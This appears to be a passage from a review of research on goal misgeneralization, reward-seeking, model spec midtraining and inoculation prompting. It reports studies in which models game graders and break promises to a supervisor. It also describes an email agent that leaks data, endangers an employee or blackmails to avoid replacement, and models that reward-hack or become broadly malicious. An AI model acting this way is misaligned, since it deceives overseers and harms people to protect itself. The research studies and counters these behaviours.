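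Developers can study AI systems far more thoroughly than psychologists can study people. They can run a system on a huge number of safe inputs, vary one detail at a time and see how each change in training affects its behavior. They can also look for changes between safe inputs that resemble the change from safe to dangerous ones, and study how the system responds. Carlsmith argues that such experiments would make the problem much easier if developers could first make sure that the system wasn't deliberately hiding how it would behave. That is hard to verify from behavior alone, so Carlsmith also considers methods for understanding what happens inside the system.

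### A vase next to the coffee machine

The world can also change after training. Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* describes a robot that learns to make coffee on a work surface that holds only mugs and ingredients. After deployment, it encounters a vase there. Nothing in its training indicates whether breaking the vase is good, bad or neutral.

In terms of rewards, suppose R is the reward function for making coffee and V is 1 when a vase breaks and 0 otherwise. Then

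R + kV

gives the same return as R in every training level, whatever the value of k. If k is −10, the robot should reach around the vase. If k is 10, it should knock the vase over. If k is zero, it should still knock the vase over whenever that saves time. Skalse and colleagues' result about transitions that can't occur describes this situation: training rewards leave k completely open.

In this case the developer could put vases in some of the training levels. Plaut accepts this, but argues that the real world is too varied for anyone to cover every situation a robot might encounter. Even a training set that covered everything possible at the time would eventually become incomplete, because new objects and customs keep appearing. The assistant that Shah and colleagues imagined, trained before the pandemic, would have needed examples of a situation its developers had never experienced.

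If a language model controls the robot, however, that model has probably been trained on many texts in which people are upset about broken vases. This earlier training can make the right choice more likely, even though the coffee levels provide no information about which choice is right. But the robot still has to apply what it learned, and texts written before training can't describe things that people invent later.

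A developer can also retrain the robot when something new turns up. This works well if the first mistake is minor, such as a broken vase, which can become a training example, but not if it is a disaster. Having people check every action would prevent some disasters, but Plaut doubts that they could do it fast enough, or for very large numbers of machines. An AI supervisor might fail in the same unfamiliar situations as the robot. Plaut proposes training agents to notice unfamiliar situations and ask for help.

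### A proxy goal that always earns reward

The grader is the program or person that scores a system's work during training. For programming tasks, it is often a set of automatic tests. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. A system can earn high rewards without being reward-seeking. The agent in the coin game, for example, could go right without any notion of a grader.

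A developer can stop the coin agent from going right by moving the coin. Reward-seeking has no equivalent remedy, because the reward in any new level is still the grader's score. If the score is correct, an agent that pursues it behaves exactly like an agent with the intended goal. If the score is wrong, the two agents behave differently, but the new level rewards the one that pursues the score. A reward-seeking model loses reward only when it is mistaken about what the grader rewards, and Højmark and colleagues expect further training to reduce such mistakes. They conclude that expanding the training distribution, the usual remedy for a proxy goal, may fail against reward-seeking.

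A model that does good work only because it expects a grader to check it has no reason to continue when it expects the grader to be absent or unable to detect bad work. Højmark and colleagues distinguish models that value the grader's approval for its own sake from models that seek approval to protect another goal, for instance by keeping developers from retraining them. A model of the second type would stop trying to please graders once they could no longer affect that other goal.

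Some models reason openly about their graders. In one transcript, a user asks for an odd number, but accompanying data show that the grader rewards even ones. The model, a version of OpenAI's o3 saved late in training, decides to ignore the user. Højmark and colleagues chose such transcripts for their clarity. They don't consider a model's written reasoning a reliable measure, because a model can act on beliefs about its grader without mentioning them.

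### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark and colleagues instead measured reward-seeking by changing the model's beliefs and observing whether its behavior changed too. They changed the beliefs with synthetic document fine-tuning, which trains a model on generated articles, memos and other texts that all treat some false claim as true. Each claim required about 4,600 documents.

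They avoided putting the claims in the prompt because the model might not believe them, or might realize it was being tested. In one transcript, GPT-5.5 treats a stated conflict between the grader and the user as a test, and writes the code the user would prefer.

Training on a claim about the grader alone would also have been misleading. A model that learns that graders reward a certain style of code might adopt it because it infers that users like it too. The researchers therefore put the grader in conflict with someone else. One copy of the model learned that the grader rewards style f and users prefer the alternative, and another copy learned the opposite. If R is the share of answers in style f, the measure of reward-seeking is

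logit R(grader rewards f, users don't prefer it) − logit R(users prefer f, grader doesn't reward it)

where logit R is the logarithm of R/(1 − R). A positive difference means that the model sides with the grader. The documents described only what graders reward and what users prefer, never what AI models do, so the model couldn't simply copy the behavior of models in the texts.

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. In nearly all comparisons, the method correctly identified whom each version had learned to please. The exception was the version trained to please users, which leaned slightly toward the grader on three of four sets of tasks. The original model already favored the grader, and this version had learned its new preference less well than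 the other two had learned theirs.

The researchers then applied the method to four checkpoints from a capabilities-focused o3 training run with no safety training. They used three harmless choices of style, such as single or double quotation marks, and compared the grader with users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, later checkpoints sided with the grader more often. Preferences changed comparatively little when the conflict was between two of the others, such as users and the law. The trend towards the grader was clear on some tasks but weak or mixed on others. Højmark and colleagues examined several alternative explanations, including that later checkpoints learn more from the documents, and found that none adequately explained the trend.

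Another experiment tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, then needed that tool to complete a programming task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completing the task, leadership prefers honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership prefers completing the task |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

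Changing the documents multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 in the early checkpoint and by nearly 70 in the late one. Before it saw any documents, the late checkpoint had broken the promise about as often as it did in the 87% condition. Its behavior changed because it learned that the grader rewards honesty. A developer who saw only the honest behavior could easily have mistaken it for a commitment to keeping promises. The same pattern appeared in a task that tempted the model to falsify reports.

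Højmark and colleagues also compared gpt-oss-120b with a version trained to cheat on programming tests. The documents shifted one style choice by 33 percentage points in the original model and 86 in the trained version, averaged over the three conflicts with the grader. Similar training increased the shift from 2 to 15 points in Kimi K2.5, another open model.

These results don't show that every model becomes reward-seeking. The o3 checkpoints had no safety training, and the experiments covered mostly programming tasks. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the experiment with Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning on tasks with automatically checkable answers, and did not find the effect. Reinforcement learning on such tasks therefore doesn't always make a model more reward-seeking, and it isn't clear which difference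 between the two models explains the different results.

### Why variety might favor reward-seeking

More varied training could even make reward-seeking more likely. The blog post *Physics of RL* illustrates this with a toy model that divides a language model's attempts at a task into those that involve reasoning about reward and those that don't. If p is the share of attempts with such reasoning, s their average reward and l the average reward of the others, the expected reward in one environment is

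ps + (1 − p)l

The post calls l the "local skill" because it comes from habits that work in one environment and may not transfer to others. Suppose that p is 0.001, s is 0.6 and l is 0.4. Reasoning about reward succeeds more often, but the model rarely does it, so training has few chances to reinforce it. If training adjusts the log-odds of p and l by following the slope of the expected reward, the push toward more reward-seeking is p(1 − p)(s − l), or about 0.0002, while the push toward more local skill is (1 − p)l(1 − l), or about 0.24. Local skill will therefore catch up with s long before reward-seeking becomes common.

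Suppose there are 1,000 such environments, and that reasoning about reward transfers fully between them while local skills don't transfer at all. The pushes toward reward-seeking add up to about 0.2, nearly as much as the push on each local skill. With a fixed amount of training, reward-seeking benefits from all of the practice, but each local skill gets only a thousandth of it. In the post's simulations, reward-seeking wins once the number of environments exceeds a threshold, which is higher if reward-seeking is rarer at the start.

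The result depends on assuming that reasoning about reward is more successful at first and transfers at least as well as local skills. The post warns against taking the model's details too seriously. One reader commented that more specific motives might make the best strategies easier to learn. Another pointed out that arithmetic also transfers well without being reward-seeking. A variety of environments should favor any useful skill that transfers, including many that developers want.

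Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), a collaboration with researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, replaces this kind of argument with a more formal one. Its framework, trait selection decomposition, quantifies the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, with the same amount of computation, more varied training favors strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward. The researchers tested the framework on several models and training setups.

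This prediction compares general strategies with specific ones, so it doesn't by itself favor reward-seeking over a general habit of doing what the developer intends. Both would earn the same reward wherever the scores are correct. Which one a model learns depends on its inductive bias, its earlier training, and how often the scores are wrong. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes reward-seeking as one of a family of motives that training would favor about equally, and says it is far from certain that any of them will arise.

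### What broader training sets can fix

Developers can broaden alignment training by adding new kinds of decisions, such as whether to accept a shutdown or how to use unexpected access to a computer system, or by presenting familiar decisions in more varied settings. Both give a model more evidence about which features of a situation should matter.

There is some evidence that the lessons carry over to situations outside training. In 2026 Jagadeesh and colleagues at OpenAI reported that reinforcement learning on realistic scenarios designed to encourage traits such as truthfulness improved results on a range of alignment tests. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, reproduced the main results with an open model, GPT-OSS-20B, using 100 training steps with 512 responses each. The model improved in subject areas it hadn't been trained on and became more resistant to prompts meant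 to make it adopt a harmful persona. But the effect was much weaker in two other models. Samyani and Jozdien suspect that their synthetic training data weren't good enough for those models, and that newer models have less room for improvement.

Broader training is most useful for ruling out the many proxy goals that nobody has listed. Each additional kind of variation can rule out some of them, and, as in the coin game, the variation doesn't have to cover every case. For the same reason, broader training partly prepares a system for a changing world. A robot that has learned to be careful with glasses, lamps and laptops will probably be careful with a vase too, but it may still fail when something entirely new appears.

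Some situations are too dangerous to create, so broader training can supply only safe substitutes for them. A model that turns down many small opportunities to gain unauthorized access may also turn down a large one. Its refusals are much stronger evidence of this if it can't tell that the small opportunities are tests, so the scenarios have to be realistic as well as varied.

Adding scenarios doesn't help when nobody can check the answers, because the developer can't reliably score answers in the new scenarios either. It also doesn't rule out reward-seeking. A model could improve on a wide range of alignment tests, including tests in unfamiliar subjects, either because it has become more honest or because it has become better at predicting what alignment graders reward. To distinguish these explanations, Højmark and colleagues had to change what the model believed about its grader.

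## Explaining the intended goal before training on examples

A developer can often describe a level that they can't build. For example, a simulator that always puts the coin in cell 5, at the end of the corridor, can't produce a level with the coin in cell 2, but the developer can still write "get the coin, wherever it is". This instruction distinguishes getting the coin from reaching the end of the corridor, which no number of rewards from the simulator can do. It helps only if the learner already connects the word "coin" with coins and not with the end of the corridor.

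### Written instructions for agents

In a 2023 master's thesis at the University of Amsterdam, *Addressing Goal Misgeneralization with Natural Language Interfaces*, Starace gave agents written instructions such as "go to the key". The policy chooses actions based on the instruction and the agent's observations. A sentence can specify which object matters, whereas a reward can't. *Interactive Model Correction with Natural Language*, from the same year, makes a similar point about classifiers. Preventing a classifier from recognizing birds by the background of the picture requires information beyond the labeled pictures, and language is one source of it.

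Explaining the goal in words doesn't help an agent that learns its vocabulary only from the training levels. If the words "get the coin" always come with a coin at the far right, they could just as well mean "go right". A large language model has an advantage because it has already encountered most words in a huge variety of texts before anyone trains it to behave in a particular way.

### Documents first, demonstrations second

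Some AI companies write long documents that describe how their models should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude. They usually then fine-tune a model on conversations in which an assistant behaves as the document describes. Li and colleagues suspect that this often fails in new situations because the conversations fit several sets of values. Their method, model spec midtraining, adds a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning.

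The new stage trains the model to predict text, as in pretraining, using synthetic documents about the spec that cover the intended behavior and the reasons for it. Fine-tuning on example conversations comes last. The conversations are as ambiguous as before, but the model now has a different inductive bias because it has already been trained on an explanation that fits them.

The documents need to be varied. Baines and colleagues, who tested the method in new settings, combined 36 subject areas with 68 types of document, from incident reports to oral histories. The material also needs to be written as documents rather than chats. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, rewrote documents about Claude's constitution as questions and answers and trained separate models on the two formats. The models trained on documents remembered the content better. The researchers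 attribute this to models acquiring most of their knowledge from documents, whereas chats mainly teach them how to use it.

### Two values from the same cheese

In the cheese experiment, Li and colleagues wrote two specs that explained the preference for cream cheese over Brie, one as valuing affordability and the other as liking American things. They trained one copy of Llama 3.1-8B, a small open model, on documents about each spec, then fine-tuned both copies on the same cheese conversations. Afterwards, the first model consistently preferred cheaper options in art, transportation and fashion, and the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. The results were averages over four training seeds.

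As a control, the researchers gave other copies the documents and general chat training but no cheese conversations. These copies expressed the values less than the models that had both the documents and the cheese conversations. But this could also happen if the documents taught the values directly and the cheese conversations strengthened them a little on their own, without either changing the effect of the other.

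Baines and colleagues therefore compared four conditions. If T is how often a model expresses a value, they calculated

T(documents and cheese) − T(cheese only) − T(documents only) + T(neither)

Suppose a model favors affordable things 50% of the time with neither kind of training, 55% after the cheese conversations alone, and 65% after the documents alone. If the two effects add up, it will favor them 70% of the time after both. If it favors them 85% of the time instead, the formula gives 15 percentage points, and the documents have changed what the model learns from the cheese conversations.

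They reproduced the experiment on six small models, as closely as the published materials allowed. The table gives the formula's result in percentage points, and an asterisk marks results whose 95% confidence interval excludes zero.

| Model | Affordability | America |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | −4.0 | +16.0* |
| Gemma | +11.5* | +4.3* |
| OLMo | −0.8 | +9.2* |
| Qwen | −2.5 | +2.0 |
| Mistral Nemo | +19.9* | +1.0 |
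| Granite | +8.4* | +6.2* |

Documents can change what a model learns from ambiguous examples, but they don't do so reliably in models of this size. Llama showed the largest effect for America and none for affordability, and Mistral Nemo showed the reverse. In three of the models, the documents about America produced stronger pro-American views without the cheese conversations than with them, so much of the documents' influence didn't depend on those conversations. Each result comes from a single training run, so the results are better evidence that the effect varies across models than of the effect in any one model.

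### An email agent that learns of its replacement

Li and colleagues also tested safety-relevant behavior by having a model work as a company's email agent. The model discovers from the messages that the company may replace it, and has a chance to prevent this by doing harm, such as leaking confidential data or endangering an employee.

The spec for this experiment explained how fear of being shut down can distort judgment, and why a system with limited knowledge shouldn't assume that the end justifies the means. It also drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence to encourage the model to be calm about its ending. Each fine-tuning conversation was one question and one answer, with no emails or tools, so these conversations looked very different from the tests.

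The table shows how often the models took harmful actions. The baseline in the middle column follows an existing method, deliberative alignment, which trains a model on answers that include written reasoning about the spec.

| Model | Before this training | Conversations with reasoning | Documents, then conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68% | 48% | 5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54% | 14% | 7% |

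Neither the documents nor the conversations alone came close to the combined result. In both models, documents followed by conversations without written reasoning also did better than conversations with reasoning but no documents. This could help developers who check a model's reasoning for bad intentions and don't want to train that reasoning directly. Baines and colleagues retested the released models and measured 3% for Qwen2.5 and 11% for Qwen3, close to the original figures.

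The documents also reduced the number of fine-tuning conversations needed. With 41 million tokens of documents (a token is a word or part of one), Qwen2.5 reached a given misalignment rate with about a fortieth of the fine-tuning data. Qwen3 needed about a sixtieth of the data if the answers contained no reasoning, and a tenth if they did. These figures don't count the documents, so the savings matter most where good demonstrations are scarce.

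With up to 80,000 conversations, the advantage could disappear. When the answers included reasoning, Qwen3 came close to zero misalignment with or without the documents, so the test was too easy to show any remaining difference. Li and colleagues conclude that the method might add little when a developer does a lot of reasoning training, and that harder tests are needed to find out.

A few contradictory examples can undo much of the benefit. Baines and colleagues replaced some of the answers with ones that contradicted the spec. With documents, Qwen2.5's misalignment rate rose from 6% with no such answers to 31% when they made up 2% of the data, and to 67%, the model's starting rate, when they made up 20%. Without documents, the rate was already 65% when they made up 2%. Qwen3 was more robust and returned to its starting rate only when 80% of the answers contradicted the spec. Li and colleagues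 had reported a gentler rise for Qwen2.5, but their curve had little room to rise because it starts at about 50% misalignment. They report 5% elsewhere for the same training.

### Rules with and without reasons

Like an example, a rule given without reasons may fit several purposes. To find out how much the reasons matter, Li and colleagues wrote three specs with the same five core rules. The first contained only the rules, the second explained the values behind each rule, and the third split the rules into many more detailed ones and was as long as the second. The amount of training data was the same for all three.

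Both longer specs reduced misalignment in the email tests. They differed more in how often the models reinterpreted a safety rule so that it seemed to justify a harmful action.

| Model | Rules only | More detailed rules | Rules with explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 20% | 12% | 2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 6% | 2% | 0% |

Demonstrations can also include explanations. Kutasov and colleagues fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant turned down an unethical shortcut. The scenarios closely resembled those in the tests, yet the misalignment rate fell only from 22% to 15%. When the answers in the transcripts also discussed the ethics of the choice, the rate fell to about 3%, and more of this data lowered it to about 1%.

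The researchers then matched that last result with a 28th of the data, using conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and asks for advice. These conversations are much less like the tests, since the assistant faces no dilemma itself and takes no action. But the misalignment rate was 19% when the researchers left out the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution. This rewriting changes more than the reasons an answer gives, so the experiment supports training on careful, well-argued answers in general, not just on explanations.

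### Rules that the examples leave out

Explanations would be most valuable for behavior that nobody can demonstrate. Baines and colleagues tested this directly with a task in which a model picks a ship's crew by following a charter or by maximizing profit. They trained a 110-billion-parameter model on 190 million tokens of documents about one motive or the other, then fine-tuned it on examples in which every choice fit both motives. When the two motives later called for different crews, the model trained on documents about the charter followed it 90% of the time, and the model trained on documents about profit chose the most profitable crew 92% of the time.

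Explanations given before training did not determine which motive the model learned when 2% of the examples favored the other motive. Those examples reduced the share of choices that followed the charter from 90% to 13%, and the share that maximized profit from 92% to 46%.

In another experiment, every example followed the charter, but only five of its seven rules for choosing a crew ever affected the choice. The other two, one of which excludes crews that have made three runs that week, appeared only in the documents. On decisions that depended on these two rules, the large model chose correctly 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a model that had not read about the charter. A smaller model improved only from 26% to 37%. These gains shrank when the researchers replaced the documents' worked examples of the two rules with general descriptions.

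Fine-tuning can even weaken what a model learned from the documents. Baines and colleagues invented a programming language, "Python 4", with rules such as ending every line with two semicolons. The fine-tuning programs used four of the rules but not four others that the documents had described. The largest model used those other four rules in about 75% of the tests that called for them before fine-tuning, but only about 50% afterwards, when it often wrote a workaround instead. The fine-tuning programs were all correct, but they also fit a version of the language without those four rules, and the model moved towards that version.

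### What happens after further training

In June 2026 a team at Google DeepMind tried the approach on Gemini 3 Flash, a much more capable model than those in the original study. They wrote a short list of good traits, trained the model on documents about a world in which Gemini has them, and then fine-tuned it on conversations that demonstrate those traits. They then tested the model in unfamiliar situations. In one, it plays a therapist while another model plays a client with delusions and tries to get the therapist to confirm them. In another, an automated auditor spends five turns trying to provoke a violation of one of the traits.

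The conversations improved behavior on every alignment test. The documents helped on most tests and often added to the effect of the conversations. But it took weeks for the team to see any benefit from the documents, and the model often became much worse at ordinary tasks. Starting from a model with no chat training seemed to help, as did documents that explained how to weigh the traits against each other and when to set them aside. If every document shows a situation that calls for a trait, the model can learn to always display it.

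Example conversations carry the same risk. To teach the model when to take initiative, the team wrote examples in which it asked the user to clarify a vague request. Each example was reasonable, but the model began to ask for clarification even when asked "What is 1+1?" Gopher's ten sample dialogues had led to almost the same behavior.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, from March 2026, reports a more negative result. The researchers started with a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models. They trained one copy on about 230,000 documents about fictional AI systems that choose to behave well, and another on as many documents about systems that choose to behave badly. A third copy was trained on neither set. The researchers then gave all three copies reasoning training on mathematics, code and similar tasks, but no safety training.

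On multiple-choice questions that resembled the documents, the models ranked as expected. On most of the chat tests, the two models that had read documents did about equally well, and at least as well as the third. On one chat test, the model that had read about badly behaved systems behaved better than the other model that had read documents. When the models worked as agents, all three had about the same average score. OpenAI suggests that both sets of documents may simply have made alignment more prominent to the model.

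Kutasov and colleagues, by contrast, found a lasting effect. Training on documents about Claude's constitution, together with stories about admirable AI systems, reduced the rate of blackmail in one test from 65% to 19%. In a separate experiment, they ran reinforcement learning on several versions of a small Claude model, and the versions already trained on documents about the constitution kept their advantage throughout.

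| Study | Subject of the documents | Later training | Behavior in unfamiliar situations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | a spec and its reasons | conversations that follow the spec | much better |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini with good traits | conversations that show the traits | better on most tests |
| Kutasov and colleagues | Claude's constitution, stories about admirable AI | chat data, then reinforcement learning for harmlessness | better, and the effect lasts |
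| OpenAI | fictional AI systems that behave well or badly | reasoning training without safety training | little consistent difference |

These results don't directly contradict each other. OpenAI's documents described what other AI systems did, not what this model should do, and the model wasn't later trained on demonstrations that the documents could explain. In reinforcement learning, Kutasov and colleagues rewarded harmless behavior, which pushes a model in the same direction as the constitution, while OpenAI rewarded correct answers. The lasting effect in Claude therefore doesn't show that the documents' influence would last through long training on mathematics and code.

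An experiment by Baines and colleagues suggests that the training method matters too. They gave a 26-billion-parameter model the charter documents and then taught it the ambiguous shipping choices in two ways. After fine-tuning on examples, it followed the charter 34 percentage points more often than a model without the documents. After reinforcement learning on the same kind of choices, the difference was 8 points, and both models usually chose the cheapest crew. Versions that reasoned before answering often applied the charter's concepts, sometimes quoting it word for word, but still picked the cheapest crew. If this holds more widely, it is a serious limitation of explaining the goal before training.

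### Whether the model has the right concept

The documents refer to a goal in words, so the model must already connect those words with the right concept. "Affordable" is an easy case. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) studied a harder case, in which the documents contradict something the model has already learned.

Jose and Stastny studied reward hacking, which means earning a reward through a loophole, for example by ending a program before the tests can run. Models that learn to do this can become misaligned in unrelated ways, probably because their pretraining text links cheating with bad character. The researchers trained Llama-3.3-70B on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as an acceptable way of helping developers find flaws. The model adopted this view and defended it in debate. The researchers then taught it to cheat, using reinforcement learning on programming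 problems with faulty tests.

The model that had read the documents became more misaligned than models that had not. Its scores in separate runs ranged from 0.37 to 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 without the documents. Training prompts that explicitly permitted the cheating did prevent the misalignment.

The same method worked when it had no existing link to overcome. Other documents described reward hackers as people who judge actions by their consequences, an idea the model had no reason to hold. After the model learned to cheat, its answers to ethical questions relied on consequences much more often. Jose and Stastny conclude that documents can add a new association, but that at this scale they can't reliably override a strong old one. Their experiments used one model and one training environment, and a larger or more specific set of documents might do better. Model size may also matter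 in unexpected ways. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (O'Brien, Young and colleagues, 2026) used documents to limit which traits spread from later training. This worked in a 120-billion-parameter model but did not carry over robustly to models with 30 billion and 550 billion parameters.

Cheese fits this pattern, since few texts link cream cheese to a general value. For the reporter that answers questions about the diamond, the concept itself is hard to explain. A developer can write "report what actually happened, not what a person would believe". But the model learned those words from texts written by people, who can only report what they believe happened, so the sentence could describe either kind of reporter.

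### Whether it applies the documents to itself

A model can learn what a spec says without acting on it, just as a person can know the rules of a religion without following them. Google DeepMind's early models could list the desired traits but did not reliably show them in conversation, and the team warns that "Knowledge doesn't always mean internalization." Kutasov and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse in a sabotage test when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Even Claude Opus 4.5 gave different answers to "what does Claude think" and "what do you think".

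Asking a model about its values is therefore a poor test of whether the documents have worked. Baines and colleagues questioned two of their models about the charter. One followed it 90% of the time, and the other, which had seen the 2% of contrary examples, followed it 13% of the time, but both discussed and endorsed it at about the same rate. Knowledge still has some connection with behavior. Among the models Kutasov and colleagues trained on different sets of documents, those that remembered the constitution better tended to blackmail less.

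Documents about what a developer wants also reveal what its graders will probably reward. A model that has read a spec might therefore accept being replaced because it shares the spec's values, or because it expects a grader to approve, like the late o3 checkpoint that became more honest when it learned that honesty was rewarded. The email tests can't distinguish between these motives, but Højmark and colleagues' method might.

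## Suppressing an unintended lesson during fine-tuning

A developer may know that a set of examples teaches something unwanted but have no better examples. For example, a collection of programming solutions may be full of tricks that pass the tests without solving the problem. Several methods change what a model learns from such answers without changing the answers. Most of these methods require the developer to name the unintended lesson, or at least detect it, whereas in model spec midtraining the developer explains the intended goal.

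### Insecure code and general malice

The standard test case is a 2025 experiment in which Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to answer ordinary programming requests with insecure code and not warn the user. On subjects unrelated to programming, the model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when training on one narrow kind of bad behavior makes a model behave badly in general.

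Training examples of insecure code fit both "write insecure code" and "be malicious", since a malicious assistant would write the same code. The accompanying requests can change which lesson the model learns. When Betley and colleagues kept the insecure code but had users request it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class, the models showed no broad misalignment on the usual test. In that test, another model judges the answers to eight open-ended questions, such as "How do I make a quick buck?"

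### Asking for the unwanted behavior

Inoculation prompting uses the same effect deliberately. The developer edits the training prompts to request the unwanted behavior, fine-tunes the model on the original answers, and leaves the request out when people use the model. Jose and Stastny's prompts permitting cheating are an example. Two groups, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) and Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), developed the technique at the same time and published it in October 2025 in papers both called *Inoculation Prompting*.

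Tan and colleagues first tested a harmless, fully ambiguous case. They rewrote every answer in a set of math questions in Spanish and in capital letters, then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on them with different instructions. The table shows how often each version expressed only one of the two traits when answering other questions, with a neutral prompt that asked it to be concise.

| Instruction during training | English in capitals | Spanish without capitals |
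|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 2% | 0% |
| Always respond in Spanish | 75% | 0% |
| Always use capitals | 0% | 96% |

The model with the neutral instruction learned both traits. Only the instruction indicated which trait to keep. However, the method was sensitive to the test prompt, and the 75% fell to 35% without the request to be concise.

Wichers and colleagues tried two other cases in which the unwanted cue was present throughout the training data. In the first, a model learned to rate restaurant reviews from 0 to 4. Every training review that mentioned ambiance was rated 3 or 4, and every other review was rated 0, 1 or 2. The test reviews reversed this pattern. An instruction stating that reviews about ambiance have higher ratings prevented most of the loss in accuracy. Instructions about a different feature, such as shoe size, worked much worse.

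In the second case, users proposed solutions to math problems and the model praised and confirmed them. The users were always right, so the examples fit both "check the solution" and "agree with the user". Most instructions telling the model that the user's solution was correct made it less likely to agree with wrong solutions later. Instructions to praise the user generally did not have this effect, although they reduced the amount of praise. The developer therefore has to identify the unwanted behavior quite precisely.

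Inoculation can help even when every training answer is bad. Wichers and colleagues trained a model only on programming solutions written to pass one visible test. With two of the four inoculation instructions they tried, the model ended up better at writing correct programs than it was before training. It could still learn from these solutions how to format code and follow requests. Adding a warning only at test time worked less well than any of the four instructions.

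The same approach greatly reduced emergent misalignment. Tan and colleagues used the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" with three sets of training examples: insecure code, cheating on tasks, and odd artistic tastes, such as liking out-of-tune recorder solos. The models kept the narrow behavior but rarely became broadly misaligned. An instruction describing code with subtle errors also worked for the insecure code, so the developer can name either the broad trait or the narrow one. But small changes in wording mattered, as "You are evil" was much less effective than "You are malicious", which almost eliminated the misalignment.

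### Why asking for a behavior can prevent it

If an instruction already makes the model behave as the examples do, fine-tuning has little left to change. Wichers and colleagues turn this idea into a simple formula. Suppose a score measures how strongly a model shows some trait. Without the instruction, its score before training is T₀, and with the instruction it is Tₛ. The training answers have a score of T*, and training is assumed to bring the model to that level when the instruction is present. If a fraction k of this change carries over to prompts without the instruction, the final score there is

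T₀ + k(T* − Tₛ)

For example, suppose a model has a sycophancy score of 10, the training answers score 90, and k is 0.8. Ordinary training would raise the model's score to 90. If an instruction first raises it to 70, training adds only 20 points, and 16 of those remain when the instruction is removed, for a final score of 26. If the instruction raises it to 90, training adds nothing, and the score returns to 10 when the instruction is removed.

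The formula predicts that the more unwanted behavior an instruction elicits before training, the more it will prevent afterwards. This lets a developer compare instructions without a training run for each. In four of five cases, elicitation before training and prevention afterwards had a correlation of 0.57 to 0.90. The exception was a model that had not yet learned to follow instructions, so none of the instructions elicited any cheating. The formula also fails to predict some differences between instructions. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked well against sycophancy, but replacing "Behave" with "Respond" made it much less effective.

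The same formula applies to traits that the developer wants, so a prompt meant to suppress an unwanted trait can also suppress a wanted one if it elicits both. In one experiment, the training answers were both empathetic and playful, and Wichers and colleagues tried to suppress only the playfulness by asking for playful answers. This request also elicited empathy, so the model learned little of either trait. When the answers were playful and brief, asking for brevity suppressed the brevity and left almost all the playfulness.

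The effect of an instruction, like that of the documents in model spec midtraining, depends on what the model already associates with its words. Tan and colleagues first trained a model to speak German as "Alice" and Spanish as "Bob". When they then fine-tuned it on German answers with the instruction "You are Alice", it still spoke Spanish as Bob. Without the first stage, the same instruction did not stop the model from speaking German as Bob.

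### Prompts that bring the behavior back

The formula also implies a weakness. Training still raises the unwanted trait to T* when the instruction is present, so restoring the instruction should bring the trait back. Tan and colleagues found that it did, and that some prompts not used in training had a similar effect. Even "You write secure code" brought out broad misalignment in models trained on inoculated insecure code.

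Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) studied such triggers systematically in *Conditional misalignment*. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favorite composer, mixed with 3,000 ordinary examples. The 90 questions all asked for answers in the same unusual format. Without inoculation, the model identified itself as Hitler in 31% of tests that used this format. They then inoculated ten models by training them with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Nine of the ten rarely or never identified themselves as Hitler when the tests omitted the instruction.

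When the researchers restored the instruction, the nine models called themselves Hitler almost every time, far more often than the model without inoculation. The prompt "When roleplaying, be funny!" had no effect on some models but made others call themselves Hitler 90% of the time, although the models differed only in their random seeds. Even "Never adopt any unexpected characters" could trigger the persona. With a different inoculation instruction, only prompts very similar to that instruction brought the persona back.

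In such cases the model still learns the unwanted lesson, but whether it shows the behavior depends on the prompt. Variants of the method have not fully solved this problem. O'Brien and colleagues used an invented token instead of an ordinary instruction, but negating the instruction or replacing the token with English synonyms often still brought back the bad behavior. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) proposes a version meant to narrow the range of prompts that trigger the behavior. Among prompts that did not directly ask for it, those with the same structure as the training instruction still tended to elicit it most.

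Diluting bad examples with good ones can hide a lesson in the same way. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and helpful, harmless conversations. Even when 90% of the examples were insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of its answers to the standard questions were misaligned. The rate rose to 25% when the prompt asked for answers as a Python string, a format that resembled the coding examples. With the same kind of prompt, the rate was still 22% when only 20% of the examples were insecure code. A developer who tested only the standard questions would have concluded that the good examples had solved the problem.

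Suppression works better when a model trains on its own answers. Dubiński and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 and another model to answer trivia questions wrongly, then fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on each model's answers separately, with the same instruction. When the test prompt included the instruction, 11.6% of GPT-4.1's answers to the standard questions were misaligned after training on its own answers, compared with 21.6% after training on the other model's. Training on its own answers also meant that similar but harmless prompts no longer triggered misalignment. Written reasoning in the training answers helped too. In an experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1, the misalignment rate under the original instruction was 3.1% with the reasoning and 6.3% without it.

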